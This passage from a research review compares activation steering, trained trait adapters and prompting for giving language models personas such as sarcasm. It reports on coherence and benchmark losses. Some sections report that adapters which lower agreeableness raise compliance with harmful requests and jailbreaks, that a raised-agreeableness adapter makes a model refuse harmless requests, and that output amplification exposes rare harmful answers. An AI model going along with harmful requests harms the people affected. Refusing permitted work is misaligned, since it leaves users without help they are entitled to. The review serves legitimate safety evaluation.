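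The trait score can fall even while the share of trait words rises, because a judge scores whole responses. The over-steered jumper answer, for example, consists almost entirely of words that suit mock enthusiasm, but it is hardly sarcastic because it no longer mocks anything in particular. The fall in the trait score is therefore compatible with the idealised model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, in which the combined probability of all the words belonging to the target concept rises with steering strength and then levels off.

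The same theory suggests that there is a usable range of strengths. As strength increases, words outside the target concept reach their peak probability before words inside it do. Between these peaks, trait words become more likely, but probability has not yet concentrated on a handful of them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this range a "sweet spot" and show that the position of the peaks depends on the prompt. A fixed coefficient may therefore be too weak for one question and too strong for another. If so, average coherence could decline smoothly even when coherence on individual prompts breaks down suddenly, at different strengths.

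Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply telling the same model to play the part. The average trait scores were:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The paper concludes that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the fact that Curie discovered radium. Its numbers fit this conclusion, but it ranks the categories differently elsewhere. It reports that in the coefficient sweep, stock characters and style habits reach the highest peaks, while personality traits peak lower and decay earlier. The rankings may differ because one uses the best coefficient and the other an average, but the discrepancy makes it risky to say which category is easiest to steer. Among style habits, steering produced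 double spacing well but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

The paper's text does not mention sarcasm, which resembles the entries at both ends of the table. Sarcasm is a disposition, like a personality trait, but it also has to draw on what the user has just said. If Bas and Novak are right, a vector should easily give an assistant a mocking tone, but it should be harder to use one to produce a good joke about, say, a shrunken jumper.

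One of the largest gains may come partly from lost coherence. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, but a model that is losing coherence also makes things up.

Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted ones. For relevance, they scored 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages probably include coefficients well past the point where the trait peaked. If so, they depend on how far Bas and Novak extended the sweep. Stopping at 5 would have made steering look better. The sweep also started at a coefficient of 1, which already adds the full average difference between responses with the trait and responses without it. Bas and Novak did not test smaller coefficients, which in theory should do the least damage.

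Strong steering may harm coherence because the vector contains more than the trait, so the harm does not show that the trait is inseparable from good writing. In one of Bas and Novak's experiments, on a vegan persona, vectors computed from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors computed from more examples could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed. If the trait caused all the damage, a better estimate of its direction should not raise the strength at which the damage begins. However, the vectors also became shorter as the number of examples grew, so the same coefficient changed the activations less. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would help show whether the difference came from the better estimate or the shorter vectors.

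Across the 50 behaviours, the length of a vector (the size of the difference between positive and negative examples) had almost no correlation with the trait score that steering achieved (r = −0.045). Researchers therefore have to test steering on a trait such as sarcasm to learn whether it works well.

The decline in coherence also occurs in larger models and appears in measures other than judge models' ratings. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty and compassion. When the researchers added the same vector everywhere, cross-entropy rose at higher coefficients, consistent with the loss of coherence in the judge's ratings.

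A steady decline in coherence also makes it easier to compare methods fairly. Heyman and Vandeputte use binary search between 0 and 10 to find the coefficient that gives a chosen coherence. Once the range is very small, they estimate the trait score at that coherence from the two nearest measurements. The search is reliable only if coherence keeps falling as strength rises, as it did on average for Bas and Novak.

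### Steering within a limit on benchmark losses

Steering coefficients differ widely in scale between experiments. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered sycophancy with coefficients as large as 500 in either direction. Some settings broke down at that extreme on Qwen, and researchers can't distinguish a change in sycophancy from a general collapse there. Raj used coefficients no larger than 2 and chose each one based on the damage it did.

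Raj computed the steering vectors with contrastive activation addition, which averages activation differences over many pairs of opposed answers. For each of seven behaviours in four models, Raj chose the layer where steering had the largest effect. The chosen layers ranged from 11 to 16 of 32 in the two Llama models and Mistral 7B, and from 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Raj then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 and kept the one that changed the behaviour most without exceeding a permitted loss of one, three or five percentage points on any of three benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). Raj tested each chosen setting unchanged on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks.

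With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases at each limit:

| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable coefficient | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Even at the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, and nearly all the failures were on the benchmarks. Four of Mistral's five settings passed at this limit, but none of Llama 2's three did. At the three-point limit, between 8 and 12 of each model's 14 settings passed.

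The one-point result probably makes steering look more harmful than it is. Raj applied the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval, so a setting could fail even if its average loss was below one point. Suppose steering changes 100 of 1,500 MMLU answers, turning 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. The average loss is zero, but the interval extends to a loss of slightly more than one point, so the setting fails. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to sample size. This sensitivity matters much less with the three-point limit.

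To measure how much behaviour changes under such a limit, Raj offered the model two answers, one that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it, and recorded the probability of each. Across all 109 distinct settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions. For example, a change of that size would raise the probability of choosing a flattering answer over a frank one from 50% to about 62%. Steering can therefore change behaviour moderately with little measured harm.

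Raj also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would change the behaviour. Random vectors of equal length and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels both had almost no effect. In a stricter test, Raj scaled random vectors until they altered the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, and the behaviour still hardly changed. The behaviour is therefore not a by-product of general disruption. Whether a vector could produce it with no disruption at all remains open.

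Raj found losses on GSM8K and in ordinary text prediction at the three-point limit, and these losses grew with the size of the push relative to the model's usual activations. The rank correlation with that relative size was 0.82 for the loss in text prediction and 0.57 for the loss in mathematics. The damage was therefore already increasing within the range judged acceptable on the benchmarks, so stable scores on those benchmarks did not mean that the behaviour was separate from the model's other abilities.

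Raj also tested steering on free text, steering three behaviours at the three-point limit and asking GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the responses from 0 to 4. Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions, from 2.29 without steering to 2.77 with the vector added and 1.35 with it subtracted. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered refusal, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. This is consistent with steering damaging the model's grasp of facts as well as changing its tendency to invent them, though the experiment can't confirm this.

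Twelve responses, all from Llama 3.1, did not end even with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Steering against refusal caused seven of these failures and steering towards hallucination caused five, out of 24 prompts each. A multiple-choice test cannot reveal this kind of failure, because the model never has to finish a response.

Raj did not test sarcasm. The closest behaviour tested was sycophancy, which transferred best to free text, though it is almost the opposite of mocking the user. This result is mildly encouraging for a sarcasm vector, but a model can become more agreeable by changing its verdict on the user's opinion, whereas sarcasm has to shape the whole response.

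### Measuring eleven side effects at once

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and measured eleven possible side effects. These cover fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to harmful requests and needless refusal of harmless ones. They tested most of the steering methods at 14 strengths.

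Yang and colleagues targeted 500 concepts from text, code and mathematics, taken from the labels of features in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler components. These concepts are not persona traits, and the researchers report no separate result for sarcasm. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each response expressed its concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers combined the eleven side effects by converting each loss into a fraction of its scale and averaging the results.

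Stronger concept expression generally came with larger side effects. No activation steering method, at any strength, expressed the concepts more clearly than a well-written prompt while doing less harm on average. That average counts the eleven side effects equally, but the result held under most other weightings. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method beat the prompt on both counts. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

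The strongest activation method was a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's trained steering that acts at every layer. On the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points, with an average side effect of 0.12. That average covers eleven measures, so it could reflect a loss of 12% of the scale on every measure, or complete failure on one and a loss of about a third on another, with no loss on the rest.

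The individual scores are more informative. The following results are for 50 English text concepts on the 9B model. The trained steering and the difference-in-means vector were used at the strengths that best balanced concept expression, relevance and fluency. All three scores run from 0 to 2, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
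|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Trained steering at every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The fixed prompt, which tells the model to mention the concept even if it is irrelevant to the question, reduces relevance more than either kind of steering. Some of the lost relevance therefore comes from the task of inserting an unrelated concept rather than from editing activations. The task explains little of the loss of fluency, since neither prompt reduces fluency much.

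The difference-in-means vector, the kind that Bas and Novak used, gained the least and lost more relevance than trained steering. This may be partly due to the examples used to compute it. Yang and colleagues used a standard template to ask another model to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", while the comparison examples had to address the instruction naturally. The resulting vector may well point towards incoherence as well as the concept. A sarcasm vector built from equally well-written sarcastic and sincere answers would not have this defect, so these results may overstate how much it would harm the output.

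Weak steering sometimes improved abilities that it was not meant to affect. On the 2B model, some vectors raised MMLU accuracy at low strength, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This is compatible with the prediction that weak steering adds little error in predicting text. Training does not directly maximise MMLU accuracy, so a slight push can raise it in one direction and lower it in the other. Yang and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that the concepts and the tested ability are entangled. If so, a vector can interact with a model's knowledge even at a strength where the average drop in accuracy across concepts is close to zero.

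How much relevance and fluency a model loses at a given steering strength also depends on the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength in English and tested it unchanged in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, the difference-in-means vector increased concept expression by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A coefficient that seems safe in English may therefore be too high for a user who writes in Korean.

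## Experiments that scale, invert and add trait adapters

Researchers can scale a trait adapter up or down, or invert it, much as they can a steering vector. But unlike a difference-in-means vector, which is computed directly from a model's activations, an adapter is trained, and the training may teach the model other things besides the trait. Experiments on adapters therefore have to show how far the adapter can be scaled up and whether the trait or the training caused a change in the model's behavior.

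In the main experiments, reported in *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026) trained ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits. They repeated the training on five other models: Qwen3 8B and 32B, and Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B. None of the adapters targets sarcasm. The closest is the one that lowers agreeableness, but an assistant can be curt and suspicious without being sarcastic.

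### Training and testing the ten adapters

Baines and colleagues modified the character training that Maiya and colleagues developed. Each adapter starts from a short description of the model, for example that it is high in openness, is not low in openness and does not vary on the other four traits. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes answers that fit the description. The first training stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The second stage fine-tunes the model on text in which it reflects on its own character and talks to itself.

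Their main change was to have the teacher write both the preferred and the rejected answer. If Llama writes the rejected answers, each pair differs in author as well as in trait. An adapter meant to raise agreeableness would then also learn to write like GLM, and so would the adapter meant to lower it. Avoiding this is probably why Baines and colleagues report that teacher-written pairs gave a cleaner direction and weaker correlations between traits, and helped the raising and lowering adapters push in opposite directions. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek V3.2 as the teacher made essentially no difference to the adapters' behaviour.

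On Llama, a judge model scored traits from −4 to 4 and rated coherence. The researchers calibrated the judge against a panel that humans had validated. They also ran MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. For the other five models, the general results come only from TRAIT and MMLU, so they mostly show how those models describe themselves, which may differ from how they behave.

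### Turning one adapter up, down and past zero

At normal strength, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, though it also changed other traits, with little or no loss on the capability tests. As the scale increased, the target trait moved in the intended direction with few reversals, which *Persona Cartography* calls "largely monotonic". Bas and Novak's steering curves, by contrast, typically rose and then fell. But their strongest steering coefficient was 20 times their weakest, so adapters might also show a peak if scaled far enough.

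Applying an adapter at a negative scale roughly reverses its effect. Gemma 3 27B tends to express frustration when it can't solve a problem, so Baines and colleagues gave it impossible puzzles over eight turns. The adapter that raises neuroticism increased the frustration, and the adapter that lowers neuroticism reduced it. Inverting either adapter had about the same effect as using the other.

The adapters had rank 64, but reducing the rank to 1 preserved the traits and the models' performance. A rank-1 adapter's effect still depends on the input, so this result does not mean that each trait is a single steering vector.

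The persona-curvature wiki (2026) records a partial replication on Qwen3.5 4B. The wiki is an unreviewed working record that Anthropic's model Claude compiled from the project's files. The replication isn't fully independent, because a co-author of *Persona Cartography* commented on the work. For *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, the project's researchers trained ten adapters from the original descriptions, using only the first stage of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged answers to 24 prompts. The table gives each change as a percentage of the room left on the judge's scale in that direction, so 50 means that a trait moved halfway to its maximum, and −50 that it moved halfway to its minimum.

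| Adapter trained to | Change in its own trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Raise extraversion | +64 | agreeableness +39 |
| Lower extraversion | −21 | neuroticism −27 |
| Raise agreeableness | +60 | openness −27 |
| Lower agreeableness | −36 | extraversion −11 |
| Raise conscientiousness | +35 | neuroticism −8, openness −8 |
| Lower conscientiousness | −48 | neuroticism +33 |
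| Raise neuroticism | +26 | conscientiousness −22 |
| Lower neuroticism | −10 | openness −15 |
| Raise openness | +68 | conscientiousness −35 |
| Lower openness | −23 | agreeableness −16 |

All ten adapters shifted their target trait in the intended direction, and eight changed it more than any other trait. Some of the changes in other traits may come from the judging. For example, the adapter for low extraversion reduced neuroticism more than extraversion, perhaps because quiet answers were scored as calm. Each adapter had only one training run and 24 answers, so the smaller changes are not reliable.

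### Adding adapters and losing capability

Baines and colleagues combined the adapter that lowers conscientiousness with the one that raises extraversion. Each of those two traits ended up close to the level its own adapter had produced alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

The persona-curvature project found larger departures from simple addition. Its researchers trained adapters on 100 personality adjectives, and for each Big Five trait they subtracted the average adapter for adjectives at the low end from the average for those at the high end. They then tested ten mixtures of the five resulting directions. According to *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), the project's unpublished summary, the median error of the additive prediction was 53% of the predicted effect, about two and a half times the noise in the judge's scores. Addition predicted the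 effects reasonably well when the directions in a mixture pushed a trait the same way, but not when they pushed it in opposite ways. The two teams' results are compatible if addition works for the traits the adapters target and fails for the side effects, but neither team tested that directly.

Baines and colleagues tested when combined adapters damage Llama's abilities by adding five at a time, one per trait, with random scales. MMLU accuracy was unlikely to fall much up to a combined scale of about 2. Losses were much more likely above that, but the combined scale predicted accuracy only loosely, and some sets of adapters did more harm than others. Larger models lost much less accuracy.

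This limit does not establish how far a single adapter can be scaled. The five weight updates are roughly equal in size. If they also pointed in unrelated directions, five adapters at a scale of 0.4 would together change the weights by 0.4 × √5, or about 0.9 times the size of one update. A single adapter at a scale of 2 has the same combined scale but would change the weights by twice the size of its update. MMLU can also miss damage to free text, as Raj's never-ending responses showed for steering.

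Baines and colleagues trained an adapter to lower conscientiousness in a model trained only on text from before 1930. They then asked it how to avoid returning to a distracting place or habit. At a scale of 1, the answer was to find more pleasant company and surroundings. At 1.5, it was a long complaint about being disturbed. At 2, the entire answer was "by not going back." A judge could reasonably rate that last answer as coherent, and it clearly shows low conscientiousness.

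### When trait strength does not follow the scale

Even if a trait always rises with the scale, it may rise unevenly. If a scale of 0.5 produces a fifth of the full effect and a scale of 0.6 produces most of it, a user who sets the adapter to half strength will get only a fifth of the trait. *Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026) addresses this problem for the Myers-Briggs types, which divide personality into four pairs of opposites, such as thinking and feeling, but it does not test sarcasm.

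One method saves a copy of the adapter after every training step as Qwen3 14B gradually acquires a trait, rather than scaling a finished adapter. It scores each copy with a personality questionnaire, discards copies from stretches of training where the scores jump about, and selects a set with evenly spaced scores. A small network then learns, by trial and error, how to mix these copies so that the model reaches a requested score. Because the mixing weights are positive and add up to 1, the method interpolates between adapters that training produced and never amplifies one beyond its trained strength.

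Chen and Pan compared Fusian with three alternatives: using only the saved copy closest to the target, prompting the model for a given percentage of the trait, and the method of *Personality Vector* (2025), which subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and scales the difference. Errors are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column shows how closely the actual scores followed the requested ones.

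| Method on Qwen3 14B | Average error | Correlation with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Fusian | 6.79 | 0.88 |
| Closest saved copy | 10.18 | 0.69 |
| Scaled personality vector | 11.36 | 0.62 |
| Prompts, two versions | 23.28 and 24.46 | 0.08 and 0.17 |

The scaled vector worked well for some traits, with correlations of 0.84 for both thinking and feeling. For intuition, the correlation was −0.15, so increasing the scale did not reliably produce more intuition. If a trait always rises with the scale but by uneven amounts, a researcher can measure it at several scales and choose the one that gives the desired level. This correction doesn't work when the trait doesn't move consistently in one direction.

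Fusian's advantage may be smaller in conversation, because Chen and Pan used the same questionnaire to train the mixing network and to test it. Questionnaire scores can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Behaviour*, part of the persona-curvature project's Personality in weight space, compares 100 adapters' scores on a standard human questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, with a judge's ratings. The correlation was 0.40 for extraversion and 0.32 for conscientiousness, but only 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness. The model tended to agree with almost any statement, even without an adapter. TRAIT, the questionnaire that Baines and colleagues used, correctly separated high and low adapters on all five traits, so the choice of questionnaire matters. Neither of Chen and Pan's two measures covers coherence or capability.

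A researcher can also create an uneven response curve by mistake. Multiplying both A and B by s, for example, multiplies the adapter's update by s², so a nominal scale of 0.5 gives a quarter of the update and a scale of 2 gives four times as much. Multiplying only one matrix avoids this. *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both*, in Personality in weight space, describes a different mistake in the persona-curvature project. The researchers left out the constant factor that LoRA software applies, 2 in this case, so a setting they had labelled as the full size of one adapter was really half that.

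### Exaggerating a fine-tune through its outputs

Researchers can also amplify a fine-tune without changing any weights. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an interpretability company, describes a method that runs the model from before the fine-tune and the one from after it side by side. At each token, it compares their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

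amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

Suppose a sarcastic model is answering the question about the jumper, and the only possible first words are "Partly" and "Congratulations". Before fine-tuning, their logits are 3 and 0, which gives "Congratulations" a probability of 5%. Fine-tuning changes the logits to 2 and 1, which raises the probability to 27%. Amplification with α = 1 changes them to 1 and 2, which raises it to 73%.

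Model diff amplification can give different text from setting the adapter's scale to 1 + α, because logits don't change linearly with that scale. One advantage of amplification is that an oversized update never alters either model's internal computation. But both models then continue from the exaggerated text, and Goodfire reports that a larger α still makes answers less coherent. The usable range depends on how much the fine-tune changed the logits. In Goodfire's experiments, α ranged from 0.3 to 20.

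Goodfire looked for harmful behaviour too rare for ordinary testing to find. It did not amplify personality traits, but its results are relevant to them because they show how quickly an unnoticed side effect can grow. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a user's husband. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. Small increases in logits multiply the probability of a rare word, and this effect compounds over a sentence.

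A trait adapter could behave in the same way. If a sarcastic adapter makes a model cruel once in several thousand answers, an evaluation at normal strength will probably miss it, but a user who increases the adapter's strength by a third may see it fairly often. This prediction is based on very small models and scaled logits, so researchers would have to test it on trait adapters. They also can't use amplification to determine how common a side effect is at normal strength. After 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, an amplified copy of OLMo 2 1B complied with a particular harmful request in 1 of 25 attempts, but the fully trained model complied in only 1 of 100.

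### Effects on harmful requests

Some side effects of trait adapters appear without any amplification. When Baines and colleagues lowered Llama's agreeableness, it complied with more harmful requests, even though agreeable people are more likely to go along with things. Their description of agreeableness included altruism as well as trust and compliance, so lowering it may have reduced the model's concern for others as well as its obligingness. This could be a problem for anyone who wants a sarcastic assistant, because sarcasm isn't very agreeable, but nobody tested whether a sarcasm adapter has the same effect.

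Raising agreeableness made Llama less likely to comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Combining the agreeableness adapter with the one that raises conscientiousness reduced compliance with jailbreaks while barely increasing refusals of harmless requests, which no single adapter did.

### Separating the trait from the training

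These results all depend on the assumption that an adapter's effects come from its trait. To check this, Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter by the same process, using a description that instructed the model not to vary on any Big Five trait. In a test of how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake, the control changed the rate almost as much as the adapter that raises agreeableness. The agreeableness adapter's effect on apologies may therefore not come entirely from agreeableness. The control's effect could come from the instruction not to vary, which may itself produce an unusual manner, or from something else in the training.

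Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. From 2,500 simulated conversations, they identified four traits on which Llama's behaviour varied, including initiative and epistemic caution. They then trained one adapter to raise initiative and one to lower it, and both lowered epistemic caution. If the change in initiative alone had caused this side effect, the two adapters should have moved caution in opposite directions.

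In a simple model, the effect of the trait (T) and the effect of the training process (P) add, so the raising adapter produces P + T and the lowering adapter produces P − T. Half their difference is T, and half their sum is P. Inverting the raising adapter gives −P − T, which reverses the training effect along with the trait. The inverted adapter should therefore differ from the lowering adapter by 2P, even if the two look alike on the trait itself.

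Baines and colleagues looked for a shared training effect in the weights. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on the ten adapters and the unedited model. The last component cleanly separated the unedited model from the adapters, and they asked whether this component was the bias of the training process. The separation is weak evidence for that, because ten equally large adapters pointing in completely unrelated directions would also produce it in the last component. When the researchers tried to improve the adapters by shifting them along this direction, the adapters lost their traits.

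The persona-curvature project has stronger evidence of a shared effect. According to *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)*, the second training stage gave all 134 of the project's adapters one direction in common, which accounted for 15% of each one's squared size. Adding that direction alone to the unedited model raised the share of answers given in character and in the first person from none to 46%. One answer that had begun "Here are a few options for the message" now began "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". With this direction added, a model asked about the ruined jumper might describe its own grief over the wool before giving the advice about lukewarm water, whatever trait the adapter was for.

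When the answer pairs were intact, adapters for similar traits pointed in similar directions. When the project's researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs, the adapters no longer fell into any pattern. The contrast between the two answers, and not just the training process, therefore determines much of what an adapter learns.

Neither T nor P can account for a third kind of effect. *OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) reports the effects of adding the project's five difference directions to the model and then subtracting them. Pushing extraversion, agreeableness, emotional stability or openness in either direction lowered conscientiousness, whereas a fixed training effect would have changed sign with the direction. Conscientiousness fell by 9% of the available room when extraversion was pushed one way and 23% when it was pushed the other.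 For openness, the falls were 8% and 42%. Openness likewise fell under both settings of every other trait. The unedited model scored high on both conscientiousness and openness, at about 5.5 out of 7, so any disturbance may tend to lower them. The judge may also read any departure from the usual polished answer as less competent. Either way, a researcher who tested only one direction could mistake a general effect of editing for a link between two traits.

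### Openness over a 15-turn conversation

The usual argument for changing weights instead of writing a prompt is that the character should last longer. Baines and colleagues tested this with openness in Llama, guessing that openness reflects a model's willingness to role-play. They compared three ways of lowering it over 15 turns: a system prompt, the adapter, and activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along a chosen direction. They ran 20 conversations for each setting.

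Openness varied a good deal without any intervention. The system prompt lowered it at first, but it drifted back towards its usual level. With either the adapter or capping, it stayed low and changed little over the 15 turns. Coherence was slightly higher with the adapter than with capping throughout.

Baines and colleagues caution that they did not calibrate the three interventions to the same strength. The adapter may have kept the text more coherent because it was the better method, or because it was set to make a smaller change. The system prompt's drift is easier to interpret because it is measured against the prompt's own earlier effect, although the effect of a more forceful prompt might have lasted longer.

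## Direct comparisons of adapters and activation steering

In direct comparisons with steering vectors, trait adapters usually produce more coherent text or change behaviour more reliably. But most of these experiments compare a trained adapter with an untrained vector, often without matching their strengths. When researchers trained both on the same text, neither was better in every respect.

### How Open Character Training makes an assistant sarcastic

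The comparison by Maiya and colleagues is the most relevant because sarcasm is one of their 11 personas. They trained each persona into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B in three stages.

The first stage is to write the persona's description, which they call a constitution. One statement for the humorous persona is that it isn't afraid to tease the user gently as long as it stays respectful. They revised the wording after testing early models.

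In the second stage, distillation, the smaller model learns from pairs of answers. GLM 4.5 Air, which is given the constitution, writes the preferred answer, and the smaller model writes the rejected one without it. The training text leaves out the constitution, so the smaller model learns to behave as it describes without being told to. This stage uses about 6 million tokens per persona.

In the third stage, introspection, the distilled model writes 10,000 pieces about its own character, such as diary entries and letters to an earlier version of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In one conversation, two sarcastic copies discuss watching paint dry in great detail. Fine-tuning on this material takes about 8 million more tokens. The final adapter is a linear combination of the adapters from the two training stages.

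Introspection seems to change the kind of sarcasm. Maiya and colleagues asked Llama what it most liked to talk about with humans. After distillation alone, it joked about cats that demand food at 4 a.m. After introspection, it mocked the question and the idea that a program has favourite subjects. Sarcasm aimed at what the user has just said is harder to produce than a string of general jokes, but the answer was not very useful, whereas the original model had listed eight topics.

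### Coherence compared with steering and prompting

Maiya and colleagues gave each version of a model the same 500 questions. GLM 4.5 Air then chose the more coherent answer in each pair, taking into account the persona both were supposed to show. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the fully trained model won, with standard errors.

| Fully trained model against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
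|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 78.4 ± 5.2 | 94.4 ± 2.4 | 82.1 ± 6.8 |
| System prompt | 89.2 ± 4.2 | 93.4 ± 4.4 | 56.5 ± 6.2 |
| Distillation only | 77.0 ± 4.1 | 75.4 ± 3.4 | 87.9 ± 3.1 |

The answers about vaccines are an example of a large difference. The adapter's answer was sarcastic but still addressed the user's claim, pointing out that doctors generally get paid whether or not people choose vaccination. The steered answer drifted away from the question and ended up discussing rickets and brain damage.

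It is less clear how far the win rates apply to sarcasm, because they are averages over all 11 personas. The standard errors suggest that win rates differed a lot between personas. Llama's standard error against steering was 5.2 points, but it would be about 0.6 if the comparisons, of which there were up to 5,500 per model, were independent. Maiya and colleagues probably calculated the error across personas. If so, the win rates of individual personas had a standard deviation of about 17 points for Llama, 8 for Qwen and 23 for Gemma. Llama's average of 78.4% could then include a win rate of only 40% for sarcasm, if the other ten personas averaged 82%.

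The judge may also have measured something other than readability. On Llama, the trained model beat the prompted one more often than it beat the steered one, which is odd because Bas and Novak found prompted answers from Llama 3.1 8B much more coherent than steered ones (about 88 against 49). Their average included very strong steering, which explains some of the difference. But a judge that considers the persona may also mark down a fluent answer for overacting, which Maiya and colleagues noticed in prompted Llama.

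Using GLM as both teacher and judge may also have biased the results. One piece of evidence against this is that the fully trained models beat the distilled ones at least 75% of the time, although both had learned from GLM's answers. But the judge may still have been biased against the steered models, which had never learned GLM's style.

The biggest problem is steering strength. For each model, Maiya and colleagues tried different steering constants by hand until the answers looked similar, and settled on 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They reasonably count this tuning as a disadvantage of steering. But they did not match the methods on a measured trait score, so the steered models may simply have been more sarcastic than the adapter models. The steered answer about vaccines suggests that 0.7 was too high for sarcasm on Llama. They used the adapters only at their trained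 strength, so the win rates don't show how coherent a strengthened adapter would be.

The vectors also came from much narrower data than the adapters, which were trained on answers to thousands of varied questions. To make the vectors, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly gave the model the prompt "please talk about anything", with and without the constitution, and took the main direction in which the activations differed. A vector made this way may include the subjects that a sarcastic assistant tends to bring up as well as its tone. The coherence result is therefore good evidence that this training method outperforms this steering method, but weak evidence that adapters outperform steering in general.

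### Staying in character

Maiya and colleagues tried to break each persona with eight instructions, such as telling the model to stop role-playing or answer in a neutral tone. According to their persona classifier, models with a system prompt often dropped the persona. Steering maintained it much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The fully trained adapters did best on average.

The prompted models had two conflicting instructions, and unsurprisingly many followed the later one. A vector or an adapter stays active whatever the user writes. This is useful if a user is trying to break the assistant's character, but some of the eight instructions are ordinary requests. If a user whose father has just died asks a sarcastic assistant to answer neutrally, it should. The test counts a neutral answer as a failure to stay in character, so a high score may partly reflect worse instruction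 following.

In the test where the original model wrote the first reply, the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, was higher after introspection than after distillation alone: 0.95 against 0.79 on Llama, 0.86 against 0.66 on Qwen and 0.95 against 0.84 on Gemma. This shows that introspection helps a persona persist after an opening reply from the original model. The test did not include steering, so these scores don't show whether introspection has an advantage over it.

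### Abilities and other traits

Maiya and colleagues ran five benchmarks on three personas: loving, misaligned, and flourishing, which tells hard truths for the good of humanity. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points. WinoGrande tests common-sense reading.

| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
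| Llama, flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Llama, loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| Llama, misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen, flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen, loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma, flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma, loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
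| Gemma, misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

They conclude that only the misaligned persona notably reduced ability. The table mostly supports this, with some exceptions. Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA with both benign personas, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. On Llama, all ten scores for the benign personas fell, though most of the drops were small enough to be noise. Qwen gained more than 7 points on WinoGrande, even with the misaligned persona, but this more likely reflects how the original model handled the test's format than a real improvement in reading.

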